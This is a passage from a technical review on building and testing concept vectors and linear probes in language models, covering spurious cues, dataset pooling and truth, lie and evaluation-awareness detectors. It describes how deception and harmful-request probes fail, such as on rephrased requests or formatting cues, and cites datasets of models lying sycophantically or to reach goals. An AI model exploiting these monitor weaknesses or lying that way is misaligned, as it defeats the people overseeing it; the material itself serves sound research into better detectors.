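How much an overlap matters also depends on how often the concepts are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two features as a product:

cosine × share of texts in which both are active × average product of their strengths in those texts

With equal strengths, a measure that multiplies cosine by co-occurrence rate gives 0.0009 for a pair with a cosine of 0.9 that occurs together in 1 text in 1,000, and 0.05 for a pair with a cosine of 0.1 that occurs together in half of all texts. In sparse autoencoders with suitably constrained weights, training mainly reduced overlap between features that were active together and left other overlaps unchanged. The measure is useful for studying how features combine inside a model. It doesn't capture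 a detector's false alarms, because those come from texts where the neighboring concept is present and the target is absent, and such texts add nothing to the product.

### Concepts that can vary independently

It would help to know which concepts should have separate directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) calls two concepts causally separable if each can change freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French and male or female. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both changes.

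By this standard, warmth and empathy seem separable. A warm host may fail to notice that a guest is miserable, and a cold interrogator may read a suspect's feelings accurately. Such characters are possible but uncommon in life and in generated stories.

Park and colleagues also argue that ordinary cosines need not reflect separability, for much the same reason as in the earlier example with changed units. A model scores each possible next word by multiplying the final activation, entry by entry, with a list of numbers for that word and adding the results. If we doubled one entry in every word's list and halved the same entry in every activation, the angles between the lists would change but the scores would stay the same, and training depends only on the scores.

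They therefore choose a way of measuring angles that makes separable concepts perpendicular, which they call a causal inner product. For two directions a and b it is

aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the word lists across the vocabulary. The formula rests on the assumption that knowing whether a random word is French says little about whether it refers to a man. For example, (2, 1) and (2, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.6. If words vary with a variance of 4 in the first entry and 1 in the second, with no correlation, the causal inner product is 2 × 2 / 4 − 1 × 1 / 1 = 0. Other formulas would satisfy the same assumptions, and Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing among them.

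An earlier test in Llama 2 covered 27 concepts, including verb endings, gender, capitalization and pairs of languages. The directions for most concepts were nearly perpendicular to each other, and the exceptions were mostly between related concepts, such as different verb forms. In 2026, *When Language Representations Interact*, by Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, extended the test to all 28 pairs of eight European languages in three newer models. Directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular, and the exceptions reflected how the languages are related. For instance, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French text from Spanish text.

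*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows that the same transformation makes almost everything perpendicular, so a value near zero is poor evidence that a model keeps two concepts apart. Words for joy came out roughly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect them to point the opposite way. Arbitrary groups of words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", gave the same result as real categories, and so did word lists filled with random numbers from an untrained model. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rely mainly on the pairs that are not perpendicular, which are informative.

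The causal inner product also needs pairs of single words that differ only in the concept. Such pairs exist for gender and for French, but it is hard to think of any for sycophancy or truthfulness, so researchers can't yet use the method to tell whether the overlaps that matter for safety are real.

A result about image models gives a separate reason to expect concepts that vary freely to have nearly perpendicular vectors. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) studied linear classifiers trained on only some combinations of concepts. They proved that if these classifiers must work on all combinations, and different training sets must yield the same predictions, each concept has to add its own component to the activation, at right angles to the others. Existing image models fit this description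 only partly, and those that fit it better also did better on unseen combinations.

### Reducing the overlap

The most direct remedy is to contrast the concept with its neighbor, as with flattery and the lie that Dana does not want to hear. For warmth and empathy, one set of stories would feature jolly hosts who miss their guests' distress, and the other reserved nurses who notice everything. This works well if the overlap came from the stories. In the example with perpendicular directions, ordinary warm and empathetic stories center on (1, 0.7) and (0.7, 1), which are 0.42 apart, while stories that show only one of the two traits center on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart.

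If the overlap is in the model, better stories won't widen the gap. In the earlier single-text example, warm and empathetic texts were 0.68 apart, while warm and cold texts were 4 apart. The number of stories needed for a stable direction grows with the inverse square of the gap, so contrasting warm with empathetic would take about 35 times as many stories as contrasting warm with cold. Each concept also has many neighbors. At 48 cents per contrast, contrasting each of the 1,036 concepts with one neighbor would cost another $500, but contrasting all 536,130 pairs would cost about $257,000.

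A researcher can remove the shared component without new stories by subtracting 0.943 times the empathy vector from the warmth vector and using the remainder as a probe. This works because, as Garg and colleagues emphasize, two concepts can overlap and still be perfectly readable, as long as each concept's probe is perpendicular to the other's direction. A shift along the empathy vector then doesn't change the warmth score.

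However, subtraction weakens the signal. The remainder has a length of 0.33, so the d-prime between warm and cold texts in the example falls from 4 to 1.33, and the AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.83. Sampling noise also matters more, because subtraction removes most of the signal but none of the noise. With 128 independently drawn stories per pole, the combined error in two typical vectors has a length of about 0.4, which is longer than the remainder. With Scherbakov and colleagues' full set of matched stories, the error is about 0.07.

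Subtracting one concept from another removes less of the second when the two overlap less. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) describes each concept by several directions and measures overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten directions per concept, sentiment had an overlap of about 0.19 with political leaning and 0.34 with depression. Removing sentiment preserved at least 80% of the structure of the other two. By contrast, removing the empathy direction from the warmth vector would preserve only 11% of the warmth vector's squared length. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that subtraction is better suited to concepts that overlap only a little, which have the least need for it.

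Subtracting the valence mode from every vector can remove part of a concept's meaning. Earning trust is a good thing, for example, so a vector for it with no good-or-bad component might no longer represent what people mean by the phrase.

A third approach is to train on several labels at once. Each text gets one label for warmth and another for empathy, and a regression estimates how much each quality contributes to the activation while holding the other fixed. This avoids a problem that Park and colleagues describe for ordinary probes, where a probe for French will learn to respond to texts about men if the French texts are disproportionately about men. The regression can separate warmth from empathy only by using texts in which the two labels disagree. If the labels have a correlation of 0.9, it needs about 5.3 times as many texts (1 / (1 − 0.81)) to reach the same precision as with uncorrelated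 labels. It also corrects only for labeled concepts.

Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, try to learn concepts without concept labels. They group inputs by how the model behaves, such as how likely it is to refuse, and learn several concepts jointly from those groups. Their method assumes that changing any one concept alone can turn at least one kind of behavior into another. On synthetic data with two hidden factors and a linear mixture, the learned features scored 1.0 for disentanglement, meaning each feature captured only one factor. A plain autoencoder scored 0.30, although its features contained just as much information about the factors overall. Nobody has a list of the concepts behind a real language model's behavior, so the assumption can't be checked directly there.

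## Cues that a vector picks up besides the concept

Concepts can overlap because their meanings do, but a vector can also pick up differences that have little to do with meaning, such as a common word, a page layout or the field behind a horse. A difference in means treats them all alike. Suppose a cue moves an activation by s wherever it appears, and it appears in a share p of the texts for the concept and a share q of the texts for its opposite. If the concept itself contributes c, the vector is

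v = c + (p − q)s

As with the answer letters A and B, the cue cancels only if it is equally common at both poles. Small imbalances across many cues also add up. Suppose 100 cues each move activations by one unit, in mutually perpendicular directions, and the share of texts containing each cue differs by 0.1 between the poles. Together they add a component of length √100 × 0.1 = 1 to the vector, as much as a single such cue that appears in every text for the concept and in none for its opposite.

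Collecting more texts of the same kind reduces random error but leaves p − q unchanged, so it does not remove the cues from the vector. Two vectors built from separate halves of a dataset can have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and still both contain the same cues.

### Distinctive words

Matched stories share a setup and a cast, but not all their words. Scherbakov and colleagues counted words in the 200 English stories for each pole of their concept pairs. "Sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of the stories about hiding one. Some telltale words appear because the generator made the contrast explicit. In a pair about secret messages, the phrase "no hidden" appears in 33 of the innocent stories and in none of the others.

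"Sorry" alone is a weak classifier, with an AUROC of about 0.60, because most of the stories about admitting an error don't contain it. Combining many such words works much better. Scherbakov and colleagues represented each story by counts of its words and two-word phrases. They computed a difference in means from these counts, without using a language model, and used it to score held-out stories. The median AUROC across the 1,036 pairs was 0.986, and removing 107 common function words only lowered it to 0.984. The method worked less well for egoism versus altruism (0.719) and truthfulness versus lying (0.834).

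The concept vectors' near-perfect scores on held-out stories are therefore weak evidence that the vectors capture more than vocabulary. To test this more directly, the researchers chose ten pairs and masked the 30 most distinctive words of each pole, 60 per pair. They replaced every occurrence with a neutral noun such as "thing" or "place" and rebuilt the vectors in Qwen3-8B. As a control, they masked 60 other words.

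After masking, eight of the ten vectors kept a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with their originals, so at most about 12% of their squared length was orthogonal to the original vector. The cosine fell to 0.91 for the universalism vector and to 0.78 for the "utilitarian push" vector, which had 39% of its squared length orthogonal to the original. Masking the control words left every cosine at 0.98 or above.

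The test rules out a few dozen favorite words as the bulk of those eight vectors, but not vocabulary in general. The stories contain thousands of other words, and a words-only classifier trained on the masked stories might still do well. Masking a word can also leave its meaning in place, since "I am thing, I was wrong" still reads as an apology. Nor does masking remove cues other than words, such as length or the way other characters react.

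Scores at individual tokens are also ambiguous. At layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, a token's score correlates at 0.44 with how strongly the preceding words favor one pole. The model could be tracking the story's meaning or just adding up evidence from its words.

### When the words point the wrong way

A stronger test uses texts in which the words suggest one answer and the meaning another. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what a request requires: outside information, a calculation, or a change to an external system. One of their 220 misleading requests states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests looking up live inventory, but the request already contains the answer.

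On these requests, probes on four models scored 20 to 24 percentage points higher than the best classifier without access to the models' activations. The classifiers without access included ones based on word counts and on sentence vectors from a separate model. The probes therefore used more than vocabulary, at least for this task.

Probes for harmful requests did much worse on a similar test. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, and the probes were over 98% accurate on data like their training data. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labeled only 8 to 37% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%.

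The probes had apparently learned how people phrase harmful requests. The recovery after paraphrasing is consistent with this and is not evidence that the probes detected that the requests were harmless. They also reacted to individual words, flagging 40 to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process". The training data made both errors likely because the harmful and ordinary requests came from different collections. Including the bread question as a negative example would have kept the probes from relying on phrasing.

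### Format and length

The same story can appear in a prompt as plain text, as a user's message or as the assistant's reply. Scherbakov and colleagues built each vector separately with five such templates, always averaging over only the story's tokens. In Qwen3-8B, the average cosine between vectors from different templates ranged from 0.918 to 0.972. Some templates named both poles before the story, but this wording was the same for each pole, so it largely canceled when one pole was subtracted from the other.

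Vectors for concepts about how an answer is produced or presented changed direction the most between templates. The table gives an agreement score for three of the templates, calculated from the cosines between their vectors. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

| Concept pair | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working backward from the goal versus only forward | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.894 |
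| Verbosity versus terseness | 0.933 | 0.918 | 0.894 |
| Mentioning one's training versus avoiding it | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.886 |
| Median of all pairs | 0.965 | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Formality versus casualness | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.968 |
| Comforting versus tormenting | 0.982 | 0.979 | 0.967 |

According to the researchers, a new template changes the register of the text, and directions that represent register rotate as a result. That is hard to reconcile with formality versus casualness, which is one of the pairs most closely tied to register but is also among the six most stable. The rotations are small, and most of the movement is along a few directions that all the concepts share.

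Format is a much bigger problem when it differs between the poles. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive layout, often with lettered options. Devbunova therefore added the two missing combinations: user prompts rewritten in a benchmark layout, and conversational prompts from a test dataset. The table gives the share of each group that a probe on Llama 3.1 8B labeled as a test.

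| Prompts | Trained on the usual two groups | Trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts in a benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe followed the layout in every group. Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so formal language wasn't the cue. Length wasn't the cue either, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two original groups. Before that, their medians were 248 and 113 characters.

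The second probe's test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, which may explain its apparent success. All the conversational test prompts came from one dialogue dataset, so the probe could have learned to recognize that dataset rather than the concept. Testing it on a fifth group, such as prompts from another dialogue collection, would help show whether it did.

Researchers can also remove the effect of length after recording the activations, by estimating how each entry changes with length and subtracting that change. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tests this on a small Qwen model. Before the model wrote any code, a probe used its activations on the programming task to predict whether the code would be correct. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.842 with length removed, compared with 0.657 for a classifier that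 used only length. Length therefore explains little of the result, but the task's difficulty might explain much of it, since the activations came only from the task.

### Instructions and probable answers

Lie detectors have a related problem when honest and dishonest examples follow different instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected true answers from a model acting as a helpful assistant and false ones from the same model playing characters such as a flat-earther. A probe could separate these perfectly using only the instruction. They therefore also put both kinds of answer after the same flat-earther instruction, and many probes from earlier work failed.

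Three test sets were built to find out what the probes had learned. In each, truth conflicts with a suspected cue. In the first, the model must answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that tracks obedience will score the wrong answer higher. In the second, earlier examples reward false answers, so the model assigns a false answer a higher probability than a true one. The third gives the model a character with false beliefs. All eight earlier probes failed at least one test.

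The researchers' own probe passed all three tests. Its training data included answers that conflicted with instructions, so its pass on the obedience test is unsurprising, and its success on the other two is better evidence.

Researchers can also test a probe on texts that contain a cue but not the concept. *Position* (2026) reports that Apollo's deception probes often gave false positives on sarcasm, on actors reciting a deceptive line and on translations of one. These texts all contain false or deceptive words, but the model is not trying to deceive anyone.

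### Scenery

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, on the activations of the image model ResNet-50. Each probe used 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then tried to build a horse probe without any images of horses. They collected 50 images that the original horse probe had mistaken for horses and trained a second probe to separate them from other images without horses.

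Across all objects, these second probes still detected the real object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The two probes for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The images that a horse probe wrongly classifies as horses presumably show the fields and fences that usually surround horses, and these alone are enough to find most horses in ordinary photographs.

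The researchers then measured what they call hard accuracy. They kept the object in each test image, replaced the background with a random image that didn't contain the object, and ran the probe again. This way, the background couldn't help the probe. Guessing would get 50% right.

| Probe | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Difference in means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
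| Trained on outlines of the object | 63.3% | 59.0% |

The first two probes lost more than four-fifths of their advantage over guessing. The third, which learned from masks marking the object's location in each image, had the lowest ordinary accuracy but the highest hard accuracy, so choosing by ordinary accuracy would have led to the wrong probe.

The drop may overstate how much the probes relied on scenery. ResNet-50 may represent a horse less clearly in an unusual picture, such as one where the horse has been pasted into a kitchen. No probe in the study had a hard accuracy much above 60%, which could mean that the probes all learned poorly or that ResNet-50's representations of these pictures contained little information about the object.

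More training images improved the logistic regression but not the difference in means. If 99 of 100 horses stand in a field, the one on a beach contributes only a hundredth of the average, so the vector still encodes the field. Logistic regression can give that horse more weight. The difference in means is therefore a good choice when the positive and negative examples are well matched, but it is risky when a cue accompanies almost every positive example.

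### Correct and incorrect programs

For program correctness, tests can determine the label, but the direction still depends heavily on how researchers obtain it. Ribeiro and colleagues tried 576 combinations of estimator, token, prompt, training data, benchmark and model. As their earlier results suggested, the better token depended on the benchmark. The prompt mattered too. On BigCodeBench, directions built from a prompt that asked about correctness chose the right program out of four 63 to 69% of the time when the test prompt also asked about it. With a test prompt that showed only the task and the code, they managed 37 to 55%. (These figures are for the difference in means at the last token.)

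The training pairs were one likely source of cues. The correct program was the benchmark's own solution, and the incorrect one was a language model's failed attempt, so the two could differ in algorithm, style and variable names. The researchers therefore made cleaner pairs by inserting a single bug into the correct program, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, and kept only the altered programs that failed their tests.

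The resulting directions separated unseen pairs of the same kind well, with 83.3% accuracy on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval. They did less well at choosing among the benchmarks' usual candidates. The table gives the average accuracy of difference-in-means directions on that task, where guessing would get 25%.

| Programs used to build the direction | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
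| Solutions and failed attempts from the same benchmark | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Solutions and failed attempts from MBPP+, another benchmark | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Tasks and programs written by a language model | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Solutions and copies with one bug, from the same benchmark | 19.6% | 47.6% |

On BigCodeBench, the cleanest pairs, each a program and a buggy copy of it, gave the worst direction. The choice of layer was partly responsible, because choosing it on the benchmark's usual candidates raised the score from 19.6% to 32.9%. Rewriting the buggy copies with new variable names and structure made no difference. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that distinguishing a program from a buggy copy of itself is a different task from judging an independent attempt.

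The 56.7% may also overstate how well the direction detects correct code. If the correct candidates in the test were also the benchmark's own solutions, their style could have helped distinguish them, and training on the one-bug pairs would have removed that cue. Testing on correct and incorrect programs written by the same language model would show how much style contributes. Either way, removing a cue from the training pairs doesn't guarantee that the resulting direction represents the intended concept.

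"Correctness" can also refer to either the program or the model's verdict on it. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses a separate probe for each.

### A checklist of controls

Researchers can keep a cue out of a vector by balancing it between the poles when they build the vector. To check whether the cue got in anyway, they can test the vector on examples where the cue and the concept point to opposite poles. They can also use simple baselines, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) does by comparing its probes with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens. The table omits topic because it enters mainly when researchers pool datasets, which the next section covers along with probes that track what a user expects.

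| Cue | When building the vector | When testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive words | Mask them, rebuild the vector and compare directions | Run a words-only classifier on the same texts, and use texts whose words suggest the wrong pole |
| Phrasing | Use the same sentence forms at both poles | Change the content and keep the phrasing |
| Layout | Include both layouts at both poles | Rewrite texts from one pole in the other's layout |
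| Length | Match the distribution of lengths | Run a length-only classifier |
| Instructions | Put both poles after the same instruction | Use true answers that break an instruction and false ones that follow it |
| Probable answers | Include improbable true answers and probable false ones | Use a context that makes false answers more likely |
| Scenery or setting | Give both poles the same setting | Replace the background at random |
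| Author or source | Take both poles from the same author | Use examples from a source left out of training |

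## What mixing datasets does to a concept vector

Researchers often pool examples from several domains, such as geography, arithmetic and medicine, hoping that the features specific to each domain will average out and leave only the concept. This sometimes works, but pooling can also add the difference between geography and arithmetic to the vector, and it can weaken the vector in every domain.

### The pooled difference in means

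In each domain, let the midpoint m be the point halfway between the average positive and the average negative, and let the concept gap δ be the average positive minus the average negative. The positives in domain i then average mᵢ + δᵢ/2, and the negatives average mᵢ − δᵢ/2. Write pᵢ for the share of all positives that come from domain i and qᵢ for the share of all negatives. The pooled averages are

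μ₊ = Σ pᵢ(mᵢ + δᵢ/2)

μ₋ = Σ qᵢ(mᵢ − δᵢ/2)

and subtracting the second from the first gives

v = Σ ½(pᵢ + qᵢ)δᵢ + Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)mᵢ

The first sum is a weighted average of the concept gaps. The second sum contains only midpoints, which reflect what the texts are about, so it adds topic to the vector. Topic behaves like any other unbalanced cue, except that every text has a topic and the domains may be much further apart than the two poles.

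Suppose two domains have midpoints m₁ and m₂ that are 10 apart, and share the same concept gap, which has length 2 and is perpendicular to the line between the midpoints. The first domain supplies 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives, and the second supplies the rest. The topic term is 0.2m₁ − 0.2m₂, so its length is a fifth of the distance between the midpoints, or 2, the same as the concept term. With this fairly mild imbalance, topic contributes as much to the vector as the concept does.

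If texts scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the concept direction alone has an AUROC of 0.92 on any mix of the two domains. The pooled vector has an AUROC of 0.84 within each domain, 0.76 on new texts with the same imbalance, and 0.56 on new texts where most of the positives come from the second domain instead.

The topic term is zero when each domain makes up the same share of the positives as of the negatives, even if the domains differ in size. Contrastive pairs guarantee this if both texts in a pair come from the same domain, as in Scherbakov and colleagues' matched stories. With unbalanced data, a researcher can compute the gap within each domain and average the gaps. In the worst case, one domain supplies all the positives and another all the negatives, as with the harmful and ordinary requests in the previous section, and the vector includes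 the entire difference between the domains.

Discriminant analysis corrects much of this error because it divides by the variation within each pole. The distance between the domains gives each pole a variance of 25 along the topic axis, compared with 1 along the concept axis, so the method gives topic only a twenty-fifth of the concept's weight. However, it needs a usable estimate of the covariance.

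### Dilution

Balancing the domains leaves the average of their concept gaps. If the gaps point in different directions, that average is a compromise. Suppose k domains have concept directions at right angles to one another, with the same d-prime in each domain and equal noise in every direction. The average direction has a cosine of 1/√k with each of them, so within each domain

d-prime along the average = d-prime along the domain's own direction / √k

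No other single direction does better in all k domains. The squared cosines between one direction and k perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at least one cosine is no larger than 1/√k.

The cost depends on how much separation there was to lose. With four domains, d-prime halves:

| Direction used | d-prime | AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The domain's own | 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
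| Average of four | 1.5 | 0.86 | 20% |
| The domain's own | 8 | above 0.999 | above 99.9% |
| Average of four | 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

In the second case, the pooled vector looks almost perfect in all four domains, although the domains share no concept direction at all.

The concept directions of real domains may partly overlap. If every pair of directions has a cosine of c, a vector averaged over k domains keeps a fraction √(c + (1 − c)/k) of the d-prime in each of those domains. In a new domain whose direction has the same cosine with the others, it keeps c / √(c + (1 − c)/k). If the directions are perpendicular, this second fraction is zero no matter how many domains are averaged. Testing on a domain left out of training is therefore much more informative than testing on new texts from the training domains.

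### One threshold for several domains

A vector can rank texts well within every domain and still fail with a single threshold, because the midpoint between positive and negative scores can differ across domains. Suppose two equally common domains each have a d-prime of 3, and the second domain's midpoint is 4 standard deviations higher than the first's. Within each domain, the AUROC is 0.98 and a threshold at the domain's own midpoint is 93% accurate. A shared threshold halfway between the two midpoints misses 69% of the positives in the first domain and flags 69% of the negatives in the second. Accuracy falls to 65% in both domains, and the AUROC over the pooled texts is 0.80.

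One remedy that requires no labels is to subtract each domain's average score before applying the threshold. But that average is midway between the positives' average and the negatives' average only if half of the domain's texts are positive. If 1% are positive, it is almost the same as the negatives' average, and the threshold flags about half of the negatives. A few labeled negatives from each domain would avoid this.

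### Negation

Mixing datasets helps most clearly when some statements contain the word "not" and others don't. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. By layer 4, the probe was almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning it almost always scored false statements above true ones.

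A probe that detects whether the city and the country match would behave this way. In a true affirmative statement they match, and in a true negated statement they don't. Write g for the part of the concept gap that follows truth and r for the part that follows the match. The gaps for the two kinds of statement are then

δ (affirmative) = g + r

δ (negated) = g − r

The average of the two gaps is g, so pooling equal numbers of examples of both kinds cancels the match component, r, and leaves the truth component, g. If g and r are perpendicular, the cosine between the two gaps is (|g|² − |r|²) / (|g|² + |r|²), which is negative when r is longer than g and positive when g is longer.

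Poulis and colleagues used a method from Bürger and colleagues to measure how much of the truth-related variation each part explained. At layer 7, the part that reverses under negation explained about 38% and the general part about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers the general part became the larger one as the other shrank. If these percentages are proportional to the parts' squared lengths, the cosine between the gaps rises from about −0.6 at layer 7 to 0 at layer 12. The probe trained only on affirmative statements did start to work on negated ones in the middle layers.

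That may also explain part of an earlier result. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes worked on none of the topics for Llama 2 7B, four for Llama 3.1 8B, and all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They attribute the trend to the models' general capability. But they tested the 8B model at layer 12, where the two parts are equal, so a later layer might have given a better result. They also counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard because 0.5 is chance level.

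A truth direction built from a mix of affirmative and negated statements about one subject can also work on another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reexamines results by Marks and Tegmark, who built truth directions from affirmative and negated statements about cities and tested them on negated statements about Spanish translations. The directions were 96% and 99% accurate in two Llama 2 models. A classifier trained on only the wording of the same city statements was 50% accurate.

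The same algebra applies to other cues that accompany truth. A model that states a fact on request is usually being both truthful and obedient. Von Klinski and colleagues separated truthfulness from obedience by building their probe from equal parts of affirmative statements, negated statements and "forced-opposite" questions, which instructed the model to give the wrong answer. When true and false answers both followed the same false-belief persona, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.976 in Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.885 for a nearly identical mix without the forced-opposite questions. On the test that pits truth against obedience, the score rose from 0.105 without those questions to 1.000 with them.

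The proportions would matter more for a difference in means. If obedience adds s to a gap of g in two of the three formats and subtracts s in the third, the average gap is g + s/3 when the formats are equally common. The forced-opposite questions would have to make up half of the data to cancel s. Logistic regression, which von Klinski and colleagues used, can find a direction perpendicular to s with either mix.

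### Seven question-answering tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, studied whether a model's activations can be used to tell if its answer is correct. Their main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and a language model judged the answers. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on the activations at the token that ends the answer.

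Probes transferred among the factual datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the probes for two sets of trivia questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had one above 0.7 and transferred well. For each of the seven tasks, a probe trained on the other six did substantially worse than one trained on the task itself. Azizian and colleagues then tried to build each task's probe as a weighted sum of the other six, using labeled examples from the target task to choose the weights. This also fell short, as did a more flexible classifier that routed each activation to one of 16 small neural networks.

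These failures are good evidence against a single direction that works for all seven tasks, but "orthogonal" is too strong a description of the cosines. In the model's 3,584 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 would be 18 times the typical size for random directions. The researchers also trained sparse probes, which use only a few entries of the activation, and most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of these entries. This low overlap adds little evidence beyond the cosines, because individual entries have no special status in the residual stream.

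A probe trained on all seven tasks together did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than each task's own probe. Azizian and colleagues regard this as further evidence that the directions are orthogonal, because overlapping directions would interfere when added. But only opposed directions would cancel. If all seven probes were identical, their sum would be the same probe with a larger weight.

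The experiment also tested whether a threshold still works on a new task. The researchers trained the probe on six tasks, fixed a threshold, and counted how often the probe accepted a wrong answer on the seventh, aiming for at most 30%. They tried the default threshold and two calibrated on the training tasks, one of them by a stricter method that allows for differences between tasks.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, mean |
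|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Calibrated | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Calibrated for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

With the default threshold, the mean was close to the target, but in a fifth of the runs the probe accepted 69% or more of the wrong answers. Shifted midpoints would produce that pattern. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, most tasks form separate clusters with right and wrong answers mixed within them, which also suggests shifted midpoints. A weak direction also contributed. Balanced accuracy at the default threshold averaged only 59%, and the strictest threshold kept out wrong answers mainly by being so strict that it also rejected three-quarters of the right ones.

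### Ten kinds of truth and lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with Llama 3.3 70B. They assembled true and false statements of five types:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical
- logical
- fictional (about Frodo's ring, for example)
- ethical

They added two new datasets and three existing tests in which a model lies to reach a goal. In the first new dataset, a user introduces herself as, for example, a physics professor and proposes an answer to a science question. The model lies if it drops the answer it gave when asked without her and agrees with her instead. The second, called expectation-inverted, puts true and false statements after a request to play a dishonest person. A true statement counts as the lie in this dataset because the user expects a false one.

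Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had AUROCs above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five types of statement also worked on the other four and on some of the goal-directed lies, but their AUROCs were only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on each, about as well as the best individual probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single domain often fails to find it.

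The AUROC of 0.28 depends on how the statements are labeled. The expectation-inverted set labels true statements as lies, so a probe trained on it that responded only to literal truth would get ordinary statements backwards and have an AUROC near 0. A probe that responded only to whether a statement met the user's expectations would have an AUROC close to 1. The actual probe fell between the two.

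Von Klinski and colleagues label such cases the opposite way, counting a true answer as honest even when the instructions demand a false one. The two groups therefore trained on similar examples with opposite labels, and each got a probe that worked on its own mix. A direction that tracks whether the model did as asked would separate the ordinary statements and the expectation-inverted ones in Ying and colleagues' data. It would not separate the sycophantic lies, because the model gives the user's proposed answer in both the honest and dishonest examples. The joint probe may therefore combine several concepts that happen to agree with the labels.

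The distance between domains also depends on how the model was trained. Probes for four of the statement types detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the versions trained as assistants. The same drop appeared in two Qwen models, but only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily.

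### Comparing probes by their scores

Many of these probes look unrelated when compared by ordinary cosine. The definitional probe has a cosine near zero with both the empirical probe and the sycophancy probe. But the definitional probe gets an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements, while the sycophancy probe gets only 0.60 on definitional ones.

Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

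aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The numerator is the covariance between the scores of probes a and b on the test texts, and the denominator is the product of the two scores' standard deviations, so the expression is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Differences between the probes along directions in which the texts hardly vary have little effect on this correlation.

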